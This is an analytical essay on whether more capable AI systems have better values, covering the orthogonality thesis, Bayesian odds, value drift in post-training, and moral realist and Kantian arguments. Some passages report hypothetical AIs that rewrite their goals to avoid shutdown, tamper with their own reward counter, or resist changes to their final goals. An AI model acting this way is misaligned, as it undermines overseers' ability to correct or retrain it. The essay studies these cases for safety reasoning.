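# Whether Better Reasoning in an AI System Is Evidence of Better Values

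## The inference from better reasoning to better values

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) replace their systems with new versions every few months. A new version is usually more capable than the old one, meaning it performs better at tasks that need knowledge, reasoning or planning. Its values have often changed too. A system's values are the standing preferences and dispositions that determine what it chooses, rather than what it knows. When the same round of training has changed both, some people take the gain in capability as a reason to trust the change in values.

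Take an invented but ordinary case. A company updates its chatbot, and the new version solves mathematics problems that defeated the old one. Users then notice that its moral answers have shifted. The old version treated eating meat as a matter of personal choice, while the new one calls it wrong in most circumstances. The old version would help a nurse word a comforting lie to a frightened patient, and the new one advises against the lie. A user who has checked the mathematics and found it better may well conclude that the moral answers are better too. The reasoning runs:

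1. The system's capability rose.
2. Its values changed in the same training.
3. So the changed values are probably better than the old ones.

The inference from better reasoning to better values needs a premise that connects capability with goodness. The usual one, which the philosopher Leonard Dung states and then criticises in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), is that a smarter agent should, other things being equal, reason better, learn better and know more, and that this should include moral reasoning and moral knowledge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people give "Smarter AIs will be more moral" as a reason to do no research on machine ethics, and lists it among dubious intuitions.

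Ordinary people readily infer better values from better reasoning. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in the United Kingdom. In the last study, participants read about an AI or a human whose intelligence jumped from very low to far above human level. The researchers defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, so the description did not indicate what those goals were. Participants still expected the AI to understand moral norms better and to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. They expected it to become more trustworthy but also more dangerous.

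### How one training run changes both

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Developers first train it on passages from an enormous collection of writing, adjusting the parameters so that the fragment that came next in the passage gets a higher probability. After enough training, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. It has also learned the arguments people make on every side of moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat or tell white lies, because the collection contains those arguments.

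Everything after that stage goes under the name of post-training. It typically begins with examples. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers, and adjust the model to make each good answer more probable given its instruction. Then comes training on rewards, or reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a second network that developers have trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. One common method maximises

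average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. With a large β the model keeps most of the habits it had before this stage.

Some tasks, such as solving an equation or writing a program that passes a set of tests, can be graded without asking what people prefer. Developers use these tasks to make reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model receives a higher reward when its final answer is correct. This reward doesn't measure the model's values, such as whether it approves of comforting lies.

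A company preparing a new version may change several of these ingredients together: more text, fresh examples, harder reward tasks, a revised account of how the model should behave. The better mathematics can then come from one ingredient and the new moral verdicts from another. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says that the model should not tell even white lies, while granting that many people find them acceptable. It also lists the welfare of animals among the values to weigh. A developer who added lines like these and many mathematics problems in the same run could end up with a model that is better at mathematics and stricter about lying, without the mathematics having caused the strictness. Such changes can also survive later training. Anthropic reports that training on documents about the constitution,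 and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved its models' alignment (roughly, how well their behaviour fits what people intend), and that the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

Training can also change a model's values when nobody intends it to. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting models on two popular collections of examples, both meant to teach models to follow instructions. They then asked the models 550 questions on contested topics and used another model to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. On immigration, one small model became much more neutral after training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, with the average probability of a neutral stance rising by 38 percentage points. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, hardly moved towards neutrality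 and became 15 points more supportive. The examples leaned the same way, as about 72% of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither collection made the models worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Stances in written answers are a limited measure of values, but the difference in stances here clearly comes from the examples.

The training stage that matters most may vary between developers. A team at Google DeepMind took two Gemini models that had learned only to predict text, trained them on examples alone, and compared them with the released versions, which had gone through every stage. The two sets behaved very similarly on tests of safety-relevant behaviour, such as cheating on a programming task or refusing harmless requests. The later stages seem to have had little effect on these traits, whatever they did for Gemini's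 problem-solving. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families.

Better reasoning could still sometimes change a model's values. A model that reasons better might notice that two of its verdicts conflict, and training might then lead it to settle on one. Values could also affect reasoning, since a disposition to check one's work would raise scores in mathematics. But a rise in capability and a change in values can also occur in the same model with no causal link between them, and a user cannot tell which of these happened just from seeing the two together.

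### What "better values" could mean

A changed verdict does not establish that values changed. Suppose both versions of the chatbot put the same weight on animal suffering, but the new one has more accurate information about farming. Its verdict on meat will change because its knowledge of the world has improved, and capability is an obvious thing to look for when assessing such knowledge.

People who say an AI system has better values may mean any of three things. The first is moral knowledge, the ability to say which acts people, or a given moral standard, count as right or wrong. The second is coherence, the degree to which the system's preferences are consistent with one another. The third is conduct, what the system does when it acts, including when acting well is to its disadvantage. Strictly, moral knowledge is not a matter of values, since it concerns what a system can report and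 not what it chooses. People bring it into the argument because a good answer to a moral question looks like a sign of good values.

Someone can have moral knowledge and still behave terribly. A swindler, for example, needs an accurate idea of what honest people expect. Coherence doesn't guarantee good values either, because a system could rank its preferences without contradiction and still put money above human life in every case. Conversely, many decent people hold views on meat, charity and lying that they could never reconcile. In his original article, Dung describes an extreme case of the gap between knowledge and conduct. A machine far more intelligent than any human might give better answers than anyone about what it ought to do, write excellent ethics papers, and have no motive to act on any of it.

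Capability is more closely tied to moral knowledge than to moral behaviour. Answering moral questions correctly resembles answering other questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that scores on a test of moral knowledge closely tracked general capability in the models of 2024, while scores on tests of behaviour did not. Developers mostly care about the behaviour. Askell and colleagues write that they are less interested in Claude's ethical theorizing than in its ethical practice, and point out that many agents with no sophistication in moral theory handle real situations wisely.

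Calling values "better" also requires a standard, and that standard cannot be capability itself. If "better values" just meant "the values of the more capable system", the inference would be valid but worthless, because whatever values training produced in the more capable system would count as better. Other possible standards include a moral theory, the considered judgement of those the system affects, and a document published by the developer. These standards will sometimes conflict. The chatbot's new refusal to help with the comforting lie is an improvement for someone who wants very strict honesty, but a loss for someone who thinks kindness sometimes comes first. Setting a standard does not require moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To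 Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes judging AI decisions by the correct moral theory if there is one, and otherwise by a compromise among the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection.

People most want to infer better values from better reasoning when they find moral answers hardest to check. If users could check an AI system's verdict on eating meat as they check a sum, they would not need to rely on its capability instead. Askell and colleagues hope that where Claude "sees further and more truly" than its makers, it can help them see better. They also warn that imperfect training could leave any given version with harmful values or mistaken views. When a very capable system gives a surprising moral answer, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is an insight people have not yet reached or an error introduced by training.

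### The inference as a matter of odds

Probability theory gives an exact way to ask how much a capability gain should count. It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 50% is odds of 1 and 75% is odds of 3. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(capability gain | better values) / P(capability gain | values not better)

The prior odds are those one would give before learning that capability rose, and the posterior odds are those one should give afterwards. The vertical bar means "given that". "Values not better" covers values that became worse and values that merely became different. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much the rise in capability should change the odds.

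If capability gains accompany 90% of good changes in values and 85% of bad ones (counting merely different values as bad), the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. A gain then raises the probability that the values are better from a prior of 50% to about 51%. If gains accompany 90% of good changes but only 30% of bad ones, the ratio is 3, and the probability rises from 50% to 75%. Evidence that nearly every improvement in values has come with a capability gain is therefore not enough for the argument, which also needs to establish how often gains come with bad changes.

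That missing figure is probably high for commercial AI, because companies seldom release a new version that performs worse. Suppose 85% of bad changes come with a capability gain. Even if every good change did too, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1 / 0.85, which would raise a prior of 50% to only about 54%. Capability gains would be too common to be strong evidence of a good change. A gain of unusual size, or in one particular skill, might be stronger evidence if it is more common among good changes than bad ones.

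The prior matters as well. With a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who began 20% confident that the new values are better ends about 43% confident, and so still thinks they are probably no better.

A ratio above 1 does not show that capability improves values, because careful developers might be good at improving both. Myers and Everett think something like this explains why more capable deployed models tend to match human moral judgements more closely. They argue that the link comes largely from deliberate and expensive safety training, and that a capable model without that training does not show the same alignment. If so, people who judge a model's morality by its intelligence may be roughly right at present, but their judgements would become less reliable if competition led companies to cut back on safety work.

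Suppose, for illustration, that careful developers conduct half of all training runs and careless developers conduct the other half. In careful runs, 90% of changes in values are good and 90% of runs bring a capability gain. In careless runs, the figures are 10% and 30%. Within each group, whether the change in values is good is unrelated to whether capability rises. Someone who knows only that capability rose should raise their probability that the change in values was good from 50% to 70%. Someone who also knows that the developer was careful should put it at 90%, and someone who knows that the developer was careless should put it at 10%, whether or not capability rose. The gain is evidence about values only because it is evidence about which kind of developer did the training.

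### How strong a claim

People who link capability with good values make claims of different strengths. The strongest claim is that greater capability guarantees better values. One clear case of a more capable system with worse values would refute it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal (something it pursues for its own sake). If the thesis is true, there is no such guarantee.

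A more modest version says that capability makes better values more likely, which requires only a ratio above 1. A single counterexample does not refute this claim, so the question becomes how often each kind of change occurs. Dung distinguishes the two versions, noting that if learning to respond to moral considerations were tied to learning in general, a very intelligent machine would be very likely, though not certain, to have good goals. This would be consistent with Bostrom's thesis as literally stated, but it would still remove much of the reason to worry about such machines. Dung does not think the connection extends to goals. Even Bentham's Bulldog, who wants humans to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values through reflection, lists intelligence as only one of six conditions. The others include stable preferences, a record of good decisions at lower stakes,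 and strong evidence against hidden motives.

A weaker claim is that greater capability is a reason to trust only the changes it produces. Suppose the new chatbot advises the nurse against the comforting lie because it correctly predicts that the patient will read the truth in a discharge letter the next morning. Better prediction produced that change, and a system that has become better at prediction deserves more trust on the point. If the chatbot advises against the lie because its developer added a rule against white lies, its skill at prediction had nothing to do with the new answer, and the rule has to be judged on its own merits. A user would see the same advice in both cases, so this weaker claim is useful only to someone who can find out why the advice changed.

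## The claim that intelligence and goals are independent

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known argument that capability cannot guarantee good values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. The name comes from the orthogonal axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. Bostrom uses deliberately pointless examples, such as a brilliant AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

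Much depends on the definition of intelligence. Bostrom means instrumental rationality: skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to a given end. (Some philosophers use "rationality" for something richer that includes having sensible ends, so Bostrom avoids the word.) A formula from decision theory shows why this kind of skill seems to fit any goal. An idealised agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

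expected utility of an action = sum over all outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Here P is the agent's estimate of how likely an outcome is if the agent takes the action, and U measures how much it values that outcome. A more intelligent agent has more accurate estimates and considers more actions, but neither improvement changes U. If someone put a minus sign in front of U, the same agent would work just as skilfully for the opposite result.

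Bostrom hedges the thesis with "in principle" and "more or less". "In principle" limits it to what is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent AI a chosen goal might be hard in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. "More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, or the processing power to let any goal guide its decisions. An intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions have nothing to do with morality. To show that capability guarantees good values, someone would have to find an exception in which high intelligence rules out cruel or trivial goals.

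### Whether beliefs can motivate

One argument for such an exception is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover that cruelty is wrong, and that anyone who believes cruelty is wrong is moved to avoid it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected the second step, because he thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who believes that a donation would save a child's life will donate only if they also want the child to live, or want something else the donation would bring, such as praise. Two people could agree on every fact about the charity, and even agree that giving is good, yet only one of them might give.

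Philosophers still dispute Hume's view, and Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on it. He describes three ways the thesis could still be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. First, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, as when a gambler sincerely believes he should spend his money on rent but bets it anyway. Second, a very intelligent agent might lack the motivating beliefs, perhaps because fully grasping a moral truth takes some faculty that prediction and planning do not. Third, engineers might build a system that has no beliefs or desires in the human sense, only a process that steers the world towards a given outcome.

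The appeal to overriding desires better supports the claim that a highly intelligent system could behave in any way than the claim that it could have any goal. If moral beliefs always motivate a little, a highly intelligent paperclip maker has at least a faint wish to do right, so it cannot care only about paperclips, though it could still behave just as badly. The argument from an alien system is less persuasive because it assumes that someone could build such a system for any goal, which is close to what the thesis is meant to establish. The suggestion that intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs is harder to dismiss, since intelligence in Bostrom's sense requires only skill at finding means to an end.

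### From possible minds to buildable ones

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. A year later Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute, defended it more fully in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that the agent could not function, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal, starting with agents that exist only in mathematics and working towards ones that people might build.

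The mathematical case rests on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but its definition works for any reward signal, and Armstrong holds that any measurable goal can be paired with such a signal. AIXI therefore shows that ideal planning does not need any particular reward. The case is less convincing for goals, because an agent built to maximise a signal may care about the signal instead of what it measures. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider a machine that tampers with the internal counter of its own progress. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broad abilities like a person's.) They conclude that its final goal was always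 a high number on the counter. Such a machine is no more moral than a paperclip maker, so this weakness in the case does not support the view that intelligence makes agents good.

Armstrong next asks whether such agents could exist in the physical world. He imagines that a being with unlimited resources and some goal G designs an AI to pursue G using only the resources our world has. The AI could be possible even though its designer is not. But an opponent of the thesis can reply that for some goals no effective design exists, so even an unlimited designer could not find one.

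Armstrong replies that this opponent must believe that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive would fail to build an efficient AI with goal G. The opponent must also believe that neither reinforcement learning nor evolution could produce one, and that the society could not achieve G itself, even if strongly motivated to. Armstrong grants that these claims all follow from the claim that no efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G, so they add no independent evidence. But that claim is hard to believe when G is something like making paperclips, which people already do in factories with some ingenuity.

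Armstrong argues that if people can build AI at about the human level, they could give it any goal that some human has had, for example by copying a human brain in software. Those goals range from the goals of saints to those of serial killers. To extend the argument beyond human goals, Armstrong imagines an AI whose main goal is its own survival, joined to a simple monitor that deletes it unless it makes progress on G. This is a weak argument about final goals, since the AI's final goal is still survival and G is only a means. Armstrong suggests that a human-like AI would come to adopt G as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors, but this is a guess about psychology. The combined system would pursue G in either case, so the people it affects would have little reason to care whether G is the AI's final goal.

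Superhuman AI is the hardest case, because the process that makes a system superintelligent, such as repeated self-improvement, might also push its goals in one direction. Armstrong's best argument involves an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle about each plan it can think of and choose the one that best achieves G. Together they would plan with superhuman foresight for any G, so someone who denies the thesis has to say that nobody could build an oracle. The combined system might miss plans that the human-level AI never thinks of, but that seems unlikely to make it kind.

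Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for AIs that people could build, not to have proved it. That seems about right. The arguments are strong against the idea that every superintelligence must end up with the same morality, but weaker against the idea that a superintelligence could not have some unusual goals.

### Whether intelligence leads to benevolence

Two years before Bostrom's paper, Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman (2010) directly considered whether a very intelligent AI would treat people well. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* examines three possible routes. Treating people well might serve the AI's other goals, the AI might acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman argue that these routes are either insufficient or unlikely for a highly intelligent AI unless someone designs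 it with benevolence in mind.

Fox and others explain the reasoning in *Benevolence*, a LessWrong wiki article. People often cooperate because they expect something in return, want a good reputation, or live among others who punish misbehaviour. Some try to show that they are truly altruistic so that others will trust them. These incentives work between agents of roughly equal power. An AI far more powerful than humans would have little to gain from human rewards and little to fear from human punishment. Cannon (2010) reports in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* that Fox, in a talk on the paper, illustrated the point with the way people treat horses.

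Lincoln Cannon agrees that nobody should rely on benevolence emerging by itself, but objects that the animal rights movement has been gaining influence. This is a fair point, because animals cannot reward anyone for campaigning on their behalf, so some people evidently came to care about them for their own sake. Fox and Shulman think a powerful AI is unlikely to change in this way, because replacing its final goals would usually make its present ones less likely to be achieved, which gives it a reason to resist the change. Bostrom makes the same argument, but notes that humans often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are. Cannon suspects that a superintelligence might also have competing goals, as existing programs do, and might adjust them.

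The argument about resisting change matters less for a chatbot that its developer updates every few months, because the developer decides how to retrain it and can change its values even when that works against its old goals.

### Possible combinations and likely ones

Companies make only a tiny fraction of the possible AI systems, and a user who wonders whether a new chatbot has better values is asking about those. Armstrong points out that any real AI will come from a specific team with specific methods and a narrow target in mind, and concludes that the thesis is mainly a warning to designers. Bostrom likewise thinks people could predict a superintelligent system's goals in some cases, for example from what its designers wanted, if they were competent, or from the human brain it copies.

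Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) draw a stronger conclusion in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. They write that if the thesis is correct, we should not expect any correlation between a machine's intelligence and its alignment with human values. This does not follow. Within limits, a person of any height could have any weight, yet taller people are heavier on average.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 200 AI systems. Of the 100 less capable ones, 40 have good values and 60 have bad values. Of the 100 more capable ones, 70 have good values and 30 have bad values. All four combinations of capability and values exist, as the thesis requires. But the correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, is

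(70 × 60 − 30 × 40) / √(100 × 100 × 110 × 90) ≈ 0.30

where 110 and 90 are the total numbers of systems with good and bad values. If the less capable systems were the better-behaved group, with the same numbers, the correlation would be about −0.30. The thesis is consistent with both results, and with zero.

The word "orthogonal" may encourage the mistake, because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". Bostrom's graph shows which points an agent could occupy, but real systems could still cluster along a diagonal. Gabriel and Ghazavi would need a further premise to predict zero correlation, such as that capability and values arise independently. That premise fails in the earlier example of careful and careless developers, and it would also fail if reasoning itself changed values. Someone who knew nothing about how developers train AI might have no reason to expect a correlation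 in either direction, but that would not be a reason to predict zero correlation. Gabriel and Ghazavi's milder point, that being good at achieving goals does not amount to having any particular goals, does follow from the thesis.

### Goals that change under pressure from others

Miller and colleagues find an ambiguity in Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals "can freely vary". They distinguish two versions:

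- Strong orthogonality: in every environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.
- Weak orthogonality: for more or less any level of intelligence and any final goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible.

They then argue against the strong version with a story about an AI that cares only about paperclips. Once it reaches human-level intelligence, it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to respect their wishes, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and the programmers know this. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, and makes its code easier to read so that they can verify the change.

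Rewriting its final goal could serve the AI's old goal better than keeping it. Suppose the unchanged AI would make 1,000 paperclips if left running, but has only a 10% chance of being left running, so it can expect to make 100. If the rewritten AI would make only 500 but has a 90% chance of being left running, it can expect to make 450. A less intelligent AI might not have worked this out, so in this case the AI's intelligence affects which final goal it has.

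How much an AI changes its goal depends on the other agents around it. An AI that is by far the most powerful agent in its environment has no need to impress anyone and can keep its original goal. One that faces a few powerful rivals will probably change its goal somewhat. Where many evenly matched AIs compete to survive, Miller and colleagues expect each to replace almost all of its original goal with whatever best influences the others.

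They acknowledge that these examples count only against strong orthogonality. The weak version is enough to rule out a guarantee of good values, because a single environment in which a brilliant agent keeps a terrible goal is a counterexample. The pressure they describe doesn't reliably push agents towards good goals either. An agent might gain by rewriting its goals so that others believe its blackmail threats, or so that it would rather get nothing than accept less than $80 of a $100 prize it has to share. Judged by its original goals, it would do even better if it could fake the rewrite. Fierce competition could also erode an agent's concern for people, just as it erodes a love of paperclips.

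### Knowledge and values that evolved together

In a more recent objection based on biology, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms survive and reproduce. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is both predicting that the berry may be poisonous and rejecting it. Vision likewise picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the background.

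Francis Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs values to filter what it considers. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and life outside chess has far more possibilities. An agent that first built a neutral model of the world and then scored every option against a single goal would never finish. Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem by learning both what is relevant and what humans value from human writing. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not propose using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

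This raises a difficulty for Armstrong's starting point, since AIXI works only by ignoring limits on computation. But a filter for relevance need not be a moral one. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades by concentrating on promising moves, and what counts as promising depends only on winning. A tiger's senses also reflect values, but most of these serve the tiger at the expense of its prey. Heylighen himself argues that natural selection promotes selfishness, so the biological evidence links intelligence to having some values, but not necessarily good ones.

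Knowledge and values can be separable even if a model learns them together. Heylighen describes the values of language models as acquired preferences, and says that models still need guardrails because users ask for bomb-making instructions and blackmail notes. Developers can add or change these preferences after the model has learned most of its knowledge, as Bhatia and colleagues did with stances on immigration. Human writing is also a mixed source of values, because it includes propaganda and crime fiction as well as condemnations of murder.

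Heylighen's argument is more useful as a prediction that when companies train models on human writing, the models will usually pick up fairly decent values along with knowledge. This could be correct even if the orthogonality thesis is true, because the thesis rules out only a guarantee of good values. Whether more capable systems are more likely to have good values depends on how people build and train them, so answering that question requires evidence about real systems.

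## Arguments that better reasoning leads to better values

Some philosophers think that good reasoning pushes an agent towards good values, regardless of who built the agent or what they wanted from it. If so, an improvement in an AI system's reasoning could give users some reassurance about its values, even if they don't know how the developer trained it.

### Moral truths that move whoever finds them

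The realist argument is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and be moved to act on them. If it is true that torturing someone for fun is wrong, just as it is true that 17 is a prime number, then a reasoner who makes fewer mistakes should be more likely to discover it. Bostrom tried to answer this argument without relying on Hume.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who co-wrote the paper on AIs that rewrite their own goals, has set out what this argument needs. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three requirements:

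1. Moral realism is true.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth. (Häggström calls this cognitivism, which most philosophers use for a different view, that moral judgements are beliefs.)
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth has to act on it. Häggström calls this moral internalism.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. Without the third requirement, a machine that cares only about winning at the board game Go could learn that killing everyone is wrong and do it anyway to improve its chances. The third requirement is stronger than motivational internalism as philosophers usually define it. Internalism says only that someone who sincerely judges an act right is at least somewhat motivated to do it, and a slight reluctance to kill everyone would not stop the Go machine.

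Someone who finds each requirement as likely as not, and treats them as independent, should give the combination a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or 12.5%. Even at 80% each, the combination would come to only about 51%. But the requirements are probably not independent, and the general rule is

P(all three) = P(realism) × P(learnable | realism) × P(internalism | realism and learnable)

The second requirement presupposes the first, because nobody can learn a moral truth that does not exist. Someone who gives each a probability of 50% must therefore also give the pair 50%, not 25%. If internalism also has a probability of 50% and is independent of the pair, the probability of all three is 25%. But internalism may well be less likely if realism is true. When a truth holds regardless of what anyone wants, it is harder to see why learning it would have to change what someone wants. If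 internalism has only a 20% chance given the other two, the probability of all three falls to 10%.

Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Based on these figures, the share who favour both could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. If the two opinions were unrelated, it would be about 27%. Dung thinks that moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably smaller. The realist argument needs a combination of views that many experts would not accept, although their opinions do not settle who is right.

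Dung's main objection is that internalism does not support this argument's conclusion. A professor of moral philosophy might give wise moral advice but feel no motivation at all to do what is right. Most internalists admit that such people could exist. They say that the professor does not sincerely judge anything to be wrong, and uses "wrong" to mean something like "what other people call wrong". In the same way, internalism does not rule out a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. It implies only that the machine's statement was not a genuine moral judgement, which does not make the machine any less dangerous.

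This objection moves the difficulty from the third requirement to the second. If making a moral judgement requires being moved by it, the realist has to explain why intelligence alone would produce such judgements when it could produce the professor's kind instead. Also, some internalists hold only that moral judgements move people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

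Even if all three requirements hold, an AI with morally better values might still do something disastrous by the standard of what people want for themselves. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example, in which the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximized. A superintelligent machine that acted on this truth would convert as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. It would kill everyone in the process, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently.

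### Whether reason can correct evolved bias

The realist argument also assumes that a reasoner can reach the moral truth from the moral opinions it starts with. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) gives a reason to doubt this. Nearly everyone thinks that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that people should return favors. Natural selection explains why, since creatures inclined to harm their children and their helpers would have left few descendants.

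Sharon Street argues that moral realists have no good account of how natural selection's influence on our moral judgements relates to moral truth. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, most of the judgements it favoured are probably mistaken, because it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to be true. Realists could reply that selection favoured ancestors who were able to see moral truths. Street considers this a poor scientific hypothesis, because caring for one's children spreads one's genes whether or not it is right.

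Street avoids the problem by giving up realism. On one antirealist view, what someone has reason to do depends on the judgements they would hold if all their attitudes were coherent. People can still be wrong about their reasons, and better reasoning can correct them, but only by bringing them closer to their own considered attitudes. Agents who start with different attitudes may therefore never agree. A machine that started out valuing paperclips might reason flawlessly and conclude that it should make more of them.

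de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, think that reason can do better than this. They build on the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who found two principles equally reasonable: that people should pursue their own good, and that they should pursue everyone's good impartially. Sidgwick despaired of choosing between them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution can settle the matter. It easily explains why people favour themselves and their families, which casts doubt on those preferences. It does not easily explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, because acting on that belief would hardly help anyone to reproduce.

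That leaves the question of how evolved creatures could come to know such a principle. Their answer, as *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (Crisp, 2025) explains, is that reasoning in general helped our ancestors survive, and that creatures who can reason can grasp truths that have no survival value of their own. People can likewise prove theorems about enormous prime numbers, which never helped anyone survive. This is a good answer to Street's charge of coincidence, but *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (Hauskeller, 2015) notes that it defends only one particular ethical judgement, not ethics as a whole.

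Roger Crisp objects that pure egoism passes the same test. Selection would favour a mixture of concern for oneself and for relatives, so it explains strict self-interest no better than strict impartiality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also point to thinkers in many traditions, including Confucianism, Christianity and Buddhism, who taught something like universal benevolence. Crisp replies that those teachings mostly depend on people's roles and on returning favours, and are far from impersonal concern for everyone's welfare. Even so, Crisp has moved towards their conclusion. Comparing two imaginary planets, he finds it easier to doubt the rationality of inhabitants who throw away happiness for no reason than of inhabitants who always sacrifice their own good to help others.

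*Evolution and impartiality* (Kahane, 2014) raises a more serious problem. Evolution explains the belief that suffering is bad at least as well as it explains favouritism towards one's family. If an evolutionary explanation discredits favouritism, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and without that belief an impartial person has much less to weigh when comparing people's interests. Any argument that rescues the belief about suffering might also rescue favouritism.

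A language model inherits many evolved biases through human writing. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, better reasoning could let it reach conclusions free of some of those biases, but if Street is right, better reasoning could only make the model's existing attitudes more coherent. In either case, the model would still need a motive to act on its conclusions.

### Whether acting for reasons brings moral commitments

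The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant tried to derive morality from reasoning itself. If Kant was right, an agent that acts for reasons already accepts moral limits by doing so, and does not have to discover moral facts in the world. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard developed one of the best-known modern versions of this argument.

One argument starts with the ability to step back from a desire. A hungry dog that finds a sandwich eats it, but a hungry person can ask whether hunger is a good enough reason to eat a colleague's sandwich. To answer, the person needs a principle about what counts as a reason, and has to treat it as a kind of law, because a principle applied only when convenient couldn't settle the question.

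Korsgaard accepts that this does not yet produce morality. Someone could make it their law to satisfy whatever desire they have at the moment, or to serve their own interests over a whole lifetime. Kant's moral law goes further and requires agents to act only on principles that all rational beings could accept as the basis for living together. To reach that law, Korsgaard argues that a sandwich or a career matters to people only because they care about it, so whoever treats their own aims as worth pursuing must already think that they themselves matter. *Valuing Our Humanity* describes this as a value that people necessarily place on themselves. They value themselves as creatures that need reasons to act, and other people are such creatures too.

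The usual objection is that consistency requires less than this. If my aims give me reasons because I matter to myself, then I must admit that your aims give you reasons, but I do not have to help you. Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone is not enough, and appeals to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a wholly private language. In her view, people can share reasons just as they share the meanings of words. This is the least convincing step, because a chess player can understand exactly why a move is good for the opponent and still hope that the opponent misses it.

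Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, mentions a counterexample from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a Caligula who aims to cause as much suffering as possible and whose plans are perfectly coherent. If this Caligula is possible, reflection does not force every agent to be moral. Korsgaard would have to say that he misunderstands something about himself, but it is hard to say what mistake he makes when he plans his next atrocity.

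The philosopher David Chalmers has considered what Kant's view would mean for AI. If greater intelligence brings greater rationality, and full rationality brings morality, then machines that rapidly became more intelligent would also rapidly become more moral. Either link could fail. Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, and a machine could become better at planning without gaining it. Chalmers leans towards Hume on this question but isn't certain. He notes that the Kantian picture has a drawback for developers, who would have less control over a machine because it might reject their values if it judged them irrational.

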